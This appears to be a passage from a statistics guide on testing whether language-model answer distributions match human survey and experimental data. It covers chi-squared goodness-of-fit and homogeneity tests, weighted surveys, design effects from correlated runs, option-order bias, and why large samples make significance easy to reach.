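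In the running example, with 100 people in the baseline, the statistic is:

(50 − 62)²/112 + (30 − 25)²/55 + (20 − 13)²/33 = 3.23

The p-value is 0.20. The test statistic differs slightly from the shortcut's 3.08 because the homogeneity test uses the pooled proportions, while the shortcut uses the human ones. The shortcut is useful for checking a published goodness-of-fit result, but the homogeneity test is the better choice when both sets of counts are available.

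In the homogeneity test, a small human sample limits how much X² can rise when the model is run more often with the same percentages. With 1,000 runs split 620, 250 and 130 against the same 100 people, the test gives X² = 6.31 and p = 0.043. As the number of runs increases without limit, X² would approach 7.09 and p would approach 0.029. The goodness-of-fit statistic, by contrast, is 61.6 at 1,000 runs and would grow without limit.

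Using the homogeneity test when the human proportions are exact causes the opposite error. If known proportions are entered as the answers of 100 people and compared with 100 runs, the false-positive rate at 2 df falls from 5% to about 0.25%, and the test misses many real differences. The same warning appears in the study of resource utilisation. The goodness-of-fit test is therefore the right one for a stipulated target or a figure from millions of people.

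### People and GPT-4 on the same tasks

People asked to change something tend to add to it, even when taking something away would work as well or better. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 shares this "addition bias". One task was to make a pattern in a four-by-four grid symmetrical by filling or emptying squares. The other was to edit a summary of a newspaper article. A response counted as additive if it left more filled squares or more words than before. Each person and each run of GPT-4 contributed one response.

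| | Additive | Subtractive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 335 (57.0%) | 253 (43.0%) | 588 |
| GPT-4 | 481 (70.7%) | 199 (29.3%) | 680 |

The pooled additive proportion is 816/1,268, or 64.4%, so the expected additive counts are 378.4 for people and 437.6 for GPT-4. The observed and expected counts differ by 43.4 in every cell, and the homogeneity test gives X² = 26.04 with 1 df, as Uhler and colleagues reported. R applies a continuity correction to two-by-two tables by default, which lowers X² to 25.4. The effect size they reported, Φ, is √(X²/N), where N is the total number of observations in both groups, and equals 0.14 here.

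If we treated the human 57.0% as exact, we would expect 387.4 additive responses from GPT-4 and get X² = 52.5, about twice the correct value. The conclusion here would be the same, because p is far below 0.001 either way.

Treating the human frequencies as exact would change the conclusion of one of the study's four experiments, which used the grid task and varied whether the instructions said "change" or "improve". Over both wordings, 74 of 119 people (62.2%) and 86 of 170 GPT-4 runs (50.6%) gave additive solutions. The homogeneity test gives X² = 3.81 and p = 0.051. Uhler and colleagues used a regression that allowed for sampling error on both sides, found p = 0.050 for the difference between people and GPT-4, and treated it as not significant. A goodness-of-fit test against the human 62.2% would give X² = 9.72 and p = 0.002, which would appear to be strong evidence that GPT-4 adds less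 often than people do on this task.

The overall result also combines two very different tasks. Pooled across experiments, the additive rates on the grids were 54.6% for people and 56.2% for GPT-4. On the summaries they were 58.8% for people and 85.3% for GPT-4, so nearly all of the overall gap comes from the summaries.

A repeat of the work with GPT-4o, a later model, found a much wider gap. Of 751 people, 407 gave additive solutions (54.2%), compared with 1,039 of 1,080 runs (96.2%). The homogeneity test gave X² = 470.78 and Φ = 0.51. The shortcut of dividing the goodness-of-fit statistic by 1 + n/m gives only 315, because it assumes that the two groups share the same proportions, which they clearly don't.

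### Why testing each group against an even split is not enough

Uhler and colleagues also tested the 816 additive and 452 subtractive responses against an even split and found X² = 104.49. This result shows an addition bias in people and GPT-4 combined, but it doesn't compare the two. Testing each group separately against an even split wouldn't compare them either. People gave 335 additive and 253 subtractive responses (X² = 11.4), while GPT-4 gave 481 and 199 (X² = 117). Both groups add significantly more often than they subtract, but the homogeneity test shows that their rates differ.

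Testing the human and model responses separately can also suggest a difference between them for which there is little evidence. If 58 of 100 people and 62 of 100 model runs answer yes, the human share isn't significantly different from half (p = 0.11), but the model's is (p = 0.016). Comparing the two shares directly gives p = 0.56.

Human and model responses can give identical results when each is tested separately against a uniform distribution, which gives each answer the same probability, even if their most common answers differ. Suppose 100 people split 50, 30 and 20 over A, B and C, and 100 model responses split 20, 30 and 50. Each set gives X² = 14 against the uniform distribution. The homogeneity test, which compares the two sets directly, gives X² = 25.7 because A is much more common among the human responses and C is much less common.

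A uniform distribution is still a useful baseline for the model. After averaging over different orders of the answer options, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the models' answers tended towards uniform. On average across the questions, they were no closer to the American population's answers than to a uniform distribution. The models also appeared to represent some groups better than others mainly because those groups' answers were closer to uniform. The newest models they tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the finding may not hold for current ones, but the check is easy to repeat. If random guessing would match a human group as well as the model does, the match is not evidence that the model has captured anything about that group.

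### A permutation test

The permutation test of Hong and colleagues uses the same statistic as the homogeneity test but doesn't rely on the chi-squared approximation. The researcher pools the human and model answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the statistic. After many repetitions, the p-value is the proportion of splits in which the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. In the running example, the pool contains 112 As, 55 Bs and 33 Cs, and about a fifth of the splits would give a statistic of at least 3.23.

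If both sets of answers come from one distribution, the labels "human" and "model" are arbitrary and every reassignment of them is equally likely. This requires the answers within each group to be independent, which Hong and colleagues assumed.

Their high rejection rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, therefore already allow for sampling error in the human data. The test rejected equality for as few as 35% of the groups when people's answers clustered on one option, but for nearly all groups on the most divided questions. A model that concentrates its answers would produce this pattern, since it can match a near-unanimous group but not a divided one. Hong and colleagues instead suggested that prompts couldn't steer the model far enough towards each group, or that its safeguards limited its answers on controversial topics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also showed substantial mismatches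 for every group, so the choice of test statistic made little difference.

Other studies suggest that models' mismatches are often too large for human sampling error to explain. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models and small samples of people with the full World Values Survey. On its measure of reliability, a sample of 16 people scored over 86% and one of 128 scored 97.6%, and even very small samples did better than the models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) took the amounts that people and four models transferred, sorted them into categories, and compared the two distributions. The chi-squared tests gave p below 0.001 in every condition, because people's transfers varied continuously and the models' were nearly binary. The study also used Fisher's exact test where an expected count fell below 5.

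### Weighted surveys

Survey organisations usually publish weighted percentages, because some groups are more likely to take part than others. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues scaled the weights to sum to 1, then calculated the human proportion for each answer by adding up the weights of the people who chose it. Weighting gives a better estimate of the population's answers, but usually with more sampling error than an unweighted estimate from a sample of the same size, because a few people with large weights can move the result.

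The effective sample size measures this loss. A common approximation is 1/Σw², where w is each person's weight and the weights sum to 1. Suppose 80 people have equal weights and another 20 each count three times as much. The 100 people then provide about as much information as 75 equally weighted ones.

We can also calculate the effective sample size from the published margin of error. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports 9,750 respondents and a margin of 1.4 percentage points. For a proportion near 50%, a simple random sample of size m has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/m), and setting this equal to 0.014 gives an m of about 4,900. The design effect is 9,750/4,900, or about 2. For the 835 respondents aged 18 to 29, the margin is 4.2 points and the effective size is about 540.

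The false-positive calculation should use these smaller numbers. Even a survey of nearly 10,000 people can be a weak baseline for one age group. With 1,000 runs and three possible answers, a goodness-of-fit test would have a false-positive rate of about 8% against the full Pew sample and about 35% against respondents aged 18 to 29.

A simple correction is to multiply the weighted percentages by the effective sample size and use the results as the human counts. If the baseline of 50%, 30% and 20% came from the whole Pew sample, the counts would be 2,450, 1,470 and 980. The homogeneity test against the model's 62, 25 and 13 would then give X² = 6.05 and p = 0.049. If the same percentages came from the youngest group, X² would be 5.26 and p would be 0.072.

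The correction is approximate because the design effect varies across questions and answers. With the individual survey responses, a researcher can use a Rao–Scott test, which adjusts the chi-squared test for the survey design. The simplest version divides X² by an average design effect. A second-order version also allows for differences between the design effects but, as SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* notes, it requires the full covariance matrix of the estimated proportions, which published tables seldom include. Rao and Scott (1984), in *On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables*, derived a correction for many tables that requires only the design effects of the individual cells and of the totals.

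These methods correct only for sampling error. Pew warns that question wording and practical difficulties can also bias a poll. Its cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics used to build the weights, such as age, education and party affiliation.

### When the model's probabilities are known exactly

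If a model answers with a single letter, the researcher may be able to read its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs. Santurkar and colleagues took the probability the model assigned to each answer letter as its next token, left out the refusal option, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The model's proportions then have no sampling error, and the human responses are the only random sample.

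The goodness-of-fit test still applies, with the roles reversed. The model's probabilities supply the expected counts, and the human counts become the observed data. Suppose the model's probabilities are exactly 62%, 25% and 13%, and 100 people split 50, 30 and 20:

(50 − 62)²/62 + (30 − 25)²/25 + (20 − 13)²/13 = 7.09

With 2 df, p is 0.029. The homogeneity test approached the same value with unlimited runs, because unlimited runs would give the model's probabilities exactly. For weighted human data, the R survey package has a Rao–Scott version of the test that compares survey answers with user-supplied probabilities.

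The sample size in this test is the number of people. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) instead multiplied a model's exact probabilities by a nominal sample size of 1,000 and treated the results as observed counts, to test whether the model's numerical predictions were normally distributed. The test rejected normality in 2,095 of 2,096 cases. X² is proportional to the invented sample size, so these p-values can't establish that the predictions are far from normal, although they may well be. In the running example, an invented size of 50 would give p = 0.21, and one of 100 would give p = 0.046. If both sets of proportions are exact, there is no chance variation to test, and the researcher should report the size of the difference.

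Some models put almost all their probability on one answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When the test uses these probabilities, the expected human counts for the other answers can be far below 1, and the p-value has to be simulated.

Some providers also reveal only part of the distribution. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens for OpenAI's models. They gave any unseen answer the smallest visible probability or the probability left over, whichever was lower. When the true probability is tiny, this guess can determine the test result, just as a made-up expected count for refusals can.

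Even when all the answer probabilities are visible, they are exact only for one prompt with the options in one order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favoured the option labelled A, so they averaged the probabilities over different orders. For questions with up to six answers, they generally used every possible order, which keeps the average exact. For OpenAI's models, they used at most 50 orders to limit the cost. An average over a random selection of orders is an estimate with its own sampling error. Reading the probabilities directly also doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers. The researcher then has to collect repeated runs and use the homogeneity test, unless the human proportions are effectively exact.

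## Whether model responses are independent observations

The tests so far treat every response as an independent observation. Whether that is correct depends on how the researcher collected the responses and what the conclusion should cover. A thousand responses could come from 1,000 runs of one prompt, from one run of each of 1,000 items (questions or scenarios), or from 25 runs of each of 40 items. The chi-squared formula can give the same result for all three, even though they contain different amounts of information.

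### Many runs of one prompt

Runs in fresh sessions meet the independence assumption, so the goodness-of-fit test is valid for that model, prompt and temperature.

Fresh runs of one model are still not a sample of respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that they may be independent draws from the model's output distribution, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Answers from a hundred people reflect the variety in what a population knows and believes, while a hundred runs reflect only the randomness in one model's output.

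Copying the sample size of a human study doesn't change this. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies that had 8,558 participants in total. It used 44 runs for the smallest condition in each study, because the smallest human condition had 44 people, and scaled the other conditions in proportion. The researcher still chooses the number of runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than the raw number of responses.

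Repeated answers are often nearly identical, even at a temperature of 1. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and GPT-4o (2024) for the probability that a person who had just performed surgery was the doctor. They ran each model 420 times at a temperature of 1.0. In half of the runs, the model first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. Claude's final estimate was 1.00 in all 210 of those runs.

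Those 210 answers show, at 95% confidence, that the probability of any other answer to that prompt is below about 1.4%. But they are weak evidence about other prompts. When the same questions came in the other order, only about a quarter of Claude's final estimates were 1.00.

In Vitali and Banaji's money-transfer task, people and models could share up to 30 cents with someone who had compared a man and a woman who each performed surgery. In one condition, that person had judged the man more likely to be a doctor, and in the other, had judged the two equally likely. Each condition had 210 runs and about 200 people. The homogeneity tests, all with 2 df, gave X² = 87.67 and 126.30 for Claude and 241.61 and 119.46 for GPT-4o.

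These differences are real for the prompts tested, but X² again depends heavily on the number of runs. When the other person had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, Claude shared nothing in all 210 runs. The X² of 87.67 implies that 70 of the 202 people shared something. If Claude had given the same answer in every run, X² would have been 10.6 with 21 runs and about 751 with 2,100. Unlike in the running example, the homogeneity statistic has no ceiling here as the number of runs grows, because some people gave answers that the model never gave.

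Near-constant answers can also hide differences between experimental conditions and bias the tests used to measure effects, according to *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025).

### One run for each item or persona

Some researchers run the model once on each of many items. If the items are a random sample of the questions their claim covers, the responses are independent observations of how the model answers such questions. The goodness-of-fit test can then check whether the model answers yes as often as people do.

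The same reasoning applies to personas, which are descriptions of people that the prompt tells the model to imitate. Running the model once for each of 1,000 randomly chosen personas can show how it answers across that population of descriptions. But all the answers come from one model. If it is wrong about how older people vote, the error affects the answers for every older persona, and adding personas doesn't reduce it.

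Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue for this reason that a good match in one setting doesn't justify substituting a model for people in another. They cite a comparison covering 156 experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, the responses also showed significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Hullman and colleagues recommend combining model responses with a human sample and correcting for the differences between the two.

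### Pooling runs from many items

When a study has many items and many runs of each, the simplest analysis adds up all the answers and tests the totals. This can make the test too lenient or too strict.

Suppose a model always answers yes to one item and no to another, and people split evenly on both. With 100 runs of each item, the pooled share of yes answers is always exactly 50%, so X² is 0 and the pooled test never rejects. Testing the items separately gives X² = 100 for each. The pooled test misses the mismatches because they cancel in the total. It also allows for random variation that this model's responses don't have.

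The within-item correlation, ρ, measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between items. For yes/no answers, it is the variance of the items' yes probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average. It is 0 if every item has the same probability of a yes, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same item. If the model says yes with a probability of 89% on half the items and 11% on the other half, p is 50% and ρ is about 0.6.

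If the claim is only about these 40 items, the pooled count varies less than the test assumes. Its variance is 1 − ρ, or 0.4, times the usual value. If a model's overall share matched the human share, a pooled test at the 5% level would reject the model only about 0.2% of the time, and the test would also miss many real differences.

It is better to calculate X² for each item against that item's human proportions, then add up the values and their degrees of freedom. With 40 yes/no items, the sum has 40 df and tests whether the model matches people on every item. Mismatches in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The expected counts must be large enough for each item separately.

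If the claim is about new items of the same kind, the pooled test is too strict. The 40 items are then a sample, and another 40 might have included more of those that the model tends to answer yes. The 25 runs of an item can't average out this variation, because they all share its yes probability. With n runs per item, the variance of the pooled proportion grows by the design effect:

1 + (n − 1)ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.6 = 15.4

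The 1,000 runs therefore carry about as much information as 1,000/15.4 = 65 independent ones. Without a correction, a goodness-of-fit test would reject a model that matches the human frequencies about 62% of the time instead of 5%. For example, if the model said yes in 540 of the 1,000 runs and the human share was 50%, the uncorrected test would give X² = 6.4 and p = 0.011. Dividing X² by 15.4 reduces it to 0.42 and raises p to 0.52.

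Running each item more often barely helps. As the number of runs grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of items divided by ρ, which is 67 here. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over more items helps far more:

| Items | Runs per item | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 40 | 25 | 15.4 | 65 |
| 10 | 100 | 60.4 | 17 |

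The same arithmetic applies to different wordings of one question. The conclusion that a model "answers as people do" is usually meant to apply beyond the particular wordings tested, so it needs the correction. *GYROval* (2026) uses the ecologist Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting repeated measurements as separate ones, and recommends analysing results item by item.

### How correlated the runs are in practice

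Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, directly measured the correlation (ρ) between repeated runs of the same item. Seven open-weight models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, with ten runs per item at a temperature of 0.7. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs of an item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. Across all the settings they tested, a standard error that treated the ten runs as independent was typically 2.7 times too small. They found no apparent link between ρ and model size.

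Other tasks give much lower correlations. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgements, reports ρ = 0.066. Even that correlation reduced 8,387 observations on 63 items to about 870 effective ones, because each item had about 133 observations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tested models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions based on each rule, reports a much higher correlation. Answers to questions from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.896, even though the questions were different, which gives a design effect of about 40.

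No single value of ρ is safe to assume, so researchers have to estimate the design effect from their own data. They can calculate the model's yes proportion for each item, then divide the variance of those proportions by p(1 − p)/n, the variance that independent runs would give. With n = 25 runs per item and an average proportion of p = 0.5, independent runs would give a variance of 0.01, so an observed variance of 0.154 means a design effect of 15.4. This calculation requires at least two runs per item and enough items to estimate a variance.

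### Three ways to correct the test

The Rao–Scott correction divides X² by an average design effect, as it does for weighted surveys. Each answer can have its own design effect, δ. With independent runs, an answer with human proportion p adds 1 − p to X² on average, and with correlated runs it adds δ(1 − p). The average design effect is therefore

Σ δ(1 − p) / (k − 1)

Suppose the 62 As, 25 Bs and 13 Cs in the running example had come from 20 wordings of the question, with five runs each, and the design effects were 4 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Their weighted average is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.8)/2 = 2.9. Dividing X² by 2.9 lowers it from 6.16 to 2.12 and raises p from 0.046 to 0.35.

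*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies this correction to 2,400 answers to prompts such as requests for the best estate agent in a city. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the outcome was whether an answer named an individual professional. The within-prompt correlation was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407.

One comparison used nine English prompts and their translations into local languages. The models named someone in 66 of 180 answers in English and 28 of 180 in the local languages. Fisher's exact test, which treated all 360 answers as independent, gave p = 0.0000073. Correcting for a design effect of 6.49 raised p to 0.074. Nine pairs of prompts were too few to rule out chance as the reason for the higher rate in English.

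A cluster bootstrap does not require estimating a design effect. The researcher randomly draws as many items as the original study had, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each item drawn, and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for model evaluations. When Żatuchin resampled individual answers instead of whole prompts, the intervals were about a third too narrow.

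The two methods can disagree. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) had 360 runs on 36 facts and a design effect of 1.69. For one difference, the interval based on the design effect included zero and the cluster bootstrap interval didn't. The paper accepted the bootstrap result because the bootstrap works with the statistic actually calculated. That preference is generally sensible, but with only 36 facts the bootstrap interval may be too narrow, so the evidence for that difference is borderline.

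Most corrections work poorly with few items. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using these standard errors in small evaluations and favours a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

With very few items, a sign-flip test is a simple alternative. The researcher calculates the difference for each item, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Żatuchin did this for the nine pairs of prompts and found p = 0.095.

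The third option is a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each item has its own random shift. For yes/no answers, the log-odds of a yes are an overall average plus the item's shift, and the regression estimates the average and the spread of the shifts. It can also handle items with different numbers of runs and include other variables, such as the wording. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this kind of regression uses the same spread for every cluster of questions. If answers are strongly correlated in some clusters and barely correlated in others, standard errors calculated directly from the clusters represent the data better.

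Converting the average log-odds in a mixed-effects model to a probability doesn't give the pooled proportion. If the average log-odds are 1, the probability of a yes answer to a typical item is 73%. But if the items' log-odds vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2, the share of yes answers over all items is only about 65%. The 65% is the figure to compare with a human percentage pooled over items.

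### People who answer several items

Human answers have the same problem when each person answers several items. Suppose 100 people each answer ten items, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 357 independent ones. In the earlier correction for a small human sample, 1 + n/m, m would be 357 instead of 1,000. With n = 1,000 independent model runs, the factor would be 3.8 instead of 2.

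*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for several texts by one writer. A design effect of 1.5 makes confidence intervals about 22% wider, because the width grows with the square root of the variance.

To correct for clustering, the standard error should be multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, compared sets of human-written counselling e-mails and rightly resampled whole conversations for their main measure. But their printed formula for the percentages in each category omits the square root. With a design effect of 4, it would make the interval four times as wide instead of twice as wide.

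In some studies, answers from the same persona are correlated, and so are answers to the same question. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models answered 116 survey questions as up to 2,700 personas, with each persona answering many questions. After the study recalculated its standard errors to allow for both correlations, the large effect of a persona's ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age were no longer significant.

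When people and a model answer the same items, an item that most people answer yes may also get more yes answers from the model. Subtracting one proportion from the other within each item cancels this shared variation, so applying a full design effect for items to both the human and the model data would overcorrect. The researcher can instead calculate the gap for each of the 40 items and test whether the average gap is zero. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in that average, so the researcher also needs the results for individual items.

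Żatuchin explains this point for the four models, which all answered the same 120 prompts, and compares the models by shuffling answers within each prompt. But for a secondary measure, Żatuchin divides X² = 12.4 by the prompt design effect of 6.06 to get 2.05, which raises p from 0.006 to 0.56. By Żatuchin's own reasoning, this correction hides evidence of a difference between the models.

### Option order and labels

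A multiple-choice prompt has to list its options in some order and label each one. The order and labels can change the model's answers, and reusing the same prompt repeats their effect in every run.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to, or farther from, the first. They tested 180 such triplets with 32 prompts each, varying the order, the labels, the wording and whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer. Each set appeared equally often in each position and with each label, so a model whose answers depended only on the content would choose each position and each label half the time. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, at a temperature of 0, chose the first option in 63.21% of cases and B over C in 74.27%.

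The effects of label and order can reinforce each other. When the labels ran A, B, C and the question asked which set was closer, GPT-4 chose B, which was also the first option, in 91.67% of cases. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label effect but strengthened the order effect. Telling the model that the order and labels were random didn't remove either effect. Llama 3.1 had similar biases. Newer models may be less affected, but a researcher can easily check by reversing the options.

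Suppose a model has no preference between two answers but chooses whichever comes first 63.2% of the time. If people split evenly and the prompt always lists the same answer first, 1,000 runs would give an X² of about 70, entirely because of the order of the answers. Order can also produce a false match if 63% of people really prefer the answer listed first.

Randomising the order and labels separately for every run removes this bias from the overall proportions. The runs remain independent because each is a fresh draw from the same mixture of layouts, so the goodness-of-fit test needs no correction. If the researcher picks a few layouts at random and runs each many times, the layouts act like items and the test needs a design-effect correction. Using every layout equally often, as Brucks and Toubia did, also removes the bias, but the pooled proportions vary less than the test assumes.

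Randomising the order of the options doesn't make a model respond to their content. A model that always chose the first option would give each of two answers exactly half the time if both orders were equally common, and would match people who were evenly divided. Reporting the proportions separately for each order would expose this. The human baseline needs the same attention, because a fixed order may have influenced people's answers too.

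## What significance means when samples are large

Even when the runs are independent and the option order is random, a result's significance depends heavily on how many runs the researcher makes. If q is the model's proportion for an answer and p is the human one, then O = nq and E = np, and the statistic becomes

X² = n × Σ (q − p)² / p

The sum depends only on the two sets of proportions. Its square root is Jacob Cohen's effect size w, so X² = nw². In the running example, X² is 6.16 with 100 runs and 61.6 with 1,000, but w is 0.25 in both cases.

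The p-value shrinks much faster than X² grows. With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value equals e^(−nw²/2), so each additional 100 runs with the same proportions multiplies it by 0.046. After 1,000 runs, it is about 4 in 100 trillion.

The smallest w that reaches p = 0.05 at 2 df is √(5.99/n). The last column of the table converts it into the share of As that a model would need to show, if its surplus came equally from B and C:

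| Runs | Smallest significant w | Share of As (people: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.245 | 62.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 53.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 50.4% |

With 10,000 runs, the test rejects a model that answers A 51.2% of the time instead of 50%, a gap too small to matter for most purposes.

### Berkson's objection and the replies to it

Berkson (1938), in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test*, observed that p tends to be small when samples are large. He predicted that if a normal curve were fitted to about 200,000 real measurements of any physical quantity, the chi-squared p-value would fall below every usual significance threshold. He concluded that a test whose large-sample result is known in advance "is no test at all", and that testing a smaller sample is no use either, since statisticians agree that a large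 sample is better than a small one.

His premise is hard to deny for language models. A model and a human population produce their answers in different ways, so there is no reason to expect their probabilities to agree to the fourth decimal place. The null hypothesis is almost certainly false, and a significant result shows only that there were enough runs to detect the difference.

In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed research on information systems, where samples often exceed 10,000. They found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a regression coefficient, and warned that this can lead researchers to claim support for results of no practical importance.

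The usual reply, which also answers Gurvich and Naumova, is that a small p-value still rules out sampling noise. Shalizi (2015), in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative*, suggests that "statistically detectable" would have been a better term than "statistically significant", because a p-value depends on the sample's size and precision as well as the size of the effect. He finds p-values more useful for goodness-of-fit tests than for estimating parameters, as long as the researcher also examines how the fit fails.

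Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, recommends reporting how large a discrepancy the data warrant. He considers a claim such as "the model answers yes more than 55% of the time" well supported if the test would very probably have given a less extreme result had the claim been false. Suppose people are evenly divided, and a model answers yes in 60 of 100 runs or in 5,100 of 10,000. Both results give p = 0.046. At a 95% level, the first warrants the claim that the model's probability of answering yes is above 51.8%, and the second only that it is above 50.2%. In simple cases, the warranted value is approximately the lower limit of a one-sided confidence interval.

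One of Spanos's main examples is less convincing. In a regression on 24.7 million observations, a coefficient of 0.004 was twice its standard error. At a level of 0.977, he finds that the data warrant a discrepancy of practically zero, and he attributes this to the sample size. But at that level, the warranted discrepancy is practically zero for any estimate two standard errors from zero, whatever the sample size. At the 0.8 level that he uses elsewhere, it would be about 0.0023 in this example, more than half the estimate.

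Other remedies tighten the significance threshold as samples grow. Spanos describes a rule of thumb that lowers it from 0.05 at 100 observations to 0.001 at 1,000 and 0.0001 at 10,000. The statistician I. J. Good proposed multiplying p by √(n/100), with a maximum of 0.5, which turns the 0.046 for 5,100 yeses into 0.46. Spanos objects that such rules are ad hoc. They also test only for exact equality and don't estimate the size of the gap.

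Dennis Lindley pointed out in 1957 that a Bayesian analysis can favor a hypothesis that a significance test rejects. Suppose one hypothesis is that the probability of a yes is exactly 50%, and under the alternative, every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The 5,100 yeses in 10,000 runs are then about 11 times as probable under the exact 50% as under the alternative. The 60 yeses in 100 runs, with the same p-value, are about equally probable under both.

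### Small errors that large samples magnify

A large sample can also turn a minor flaw in the procedure into a significant result. Suppose a model matches people exactly, but the software that reads its responses records 2% of them as A regardless of their content. This error changes the recorded proportions to 51%, 29.4% and 19.6%, which makes w 0.02. The test rejects the model in about 5% of sets of 100 runs, 8% of sets of 1,000, 42% of sets of 10,000 and almost all sets of 100,000.

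Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, report a similar case using the heights of 2,603 women. When the heights were given to a tenth of a centimetre, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant departure from a normal distribution (p above 0.10). After they rounded the heights to whole centimetres, p fell to 0.000.

Extra runs reduce random error but do not reduce such flaws. Spanos therefore holds that a large sample helps only if the test's assumptions are valid, and cites a case in which invalid assumptions raised a nominal 5% error rate to about 97%. For language models, this means checking a sample of the recorded answers by hand and correcting for any design effect before interpreting a tiny p-value.

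### Buying significance, and the limit set by the human sample

A researcher studying a language model can often collect more data by leaving a script running, while a psychologist has to recruit more people. This makes significance easy to reach with a model. If the observed w is 0.05, about 2,400 runs will make it significant at 2 df. The same w is not significant at 100 runs, so a researcher who prefers to report a match can stop there.

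The researcher should therefore fix the number of runs in advance. Checking the result along the way also causes false alarms. A researcher who tests a yes/no question after every 100 runs and stops at the first p below 0.05 will reject a perfectly matching model about 19% of the time within 1,000 runs.

The human sample limits what extra runs can achieve. A homogeneity test of n runs against m people carries about as much information as a goodness-of-fit test with nm/(n + m) observations. This number is always smaller than m. With 200 people, it grows as follows:

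| Runs | Effective size | Smallest significant w |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 196 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0.17 |

Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the equivalent of only 29 observations, and no number of runs provides more information than 200 observations would. A goodness-of-fit test against these 200 people doesn't account for this limit, so a w of 0.024 would be significant with 10,000 runs. The exception is an answer that some people gave and the model never gives, as in Vitali and Banaji's money-transfer task.

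### Measuring the size of the gap

Because w doesn't grow with n, it is the natural figure to report beside the p-value. It can exceed 1. In the running example, a model that always answered A would have w = 1, and one that always answered C would have w = 2.

Many programs report Cramér's V, which divides X² by the sample size and by a number that depends on the dimensions of the table. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, give V = √(X²/n) for a goodness-of-fit test, which makes V equal to w. They adopted it after the chi-squared test proved useless on 1.97 million rows of flight-simulation data. One variable was nearly uniform by design, but the test rejected a uniform distribution however they grouped the values.

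Some software also divides by k − 1, which would lower V in the running example from 0.25 to 0.18. This seems to have happened in the flight study. For the distance between two aircraft, sorted into 100 bins, Stefani and colleagues report V = 0.021, which they rate as an "excellent" fit, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0236. Doubling this divergence gives approximately w² when two distributions are close, so w should be about 0.22, which is only "moderate" on their scale. Dividing 0.22 by √99 gives about 0.022, very close to the V they report. A report should therefore give the formula for V as well as its name.

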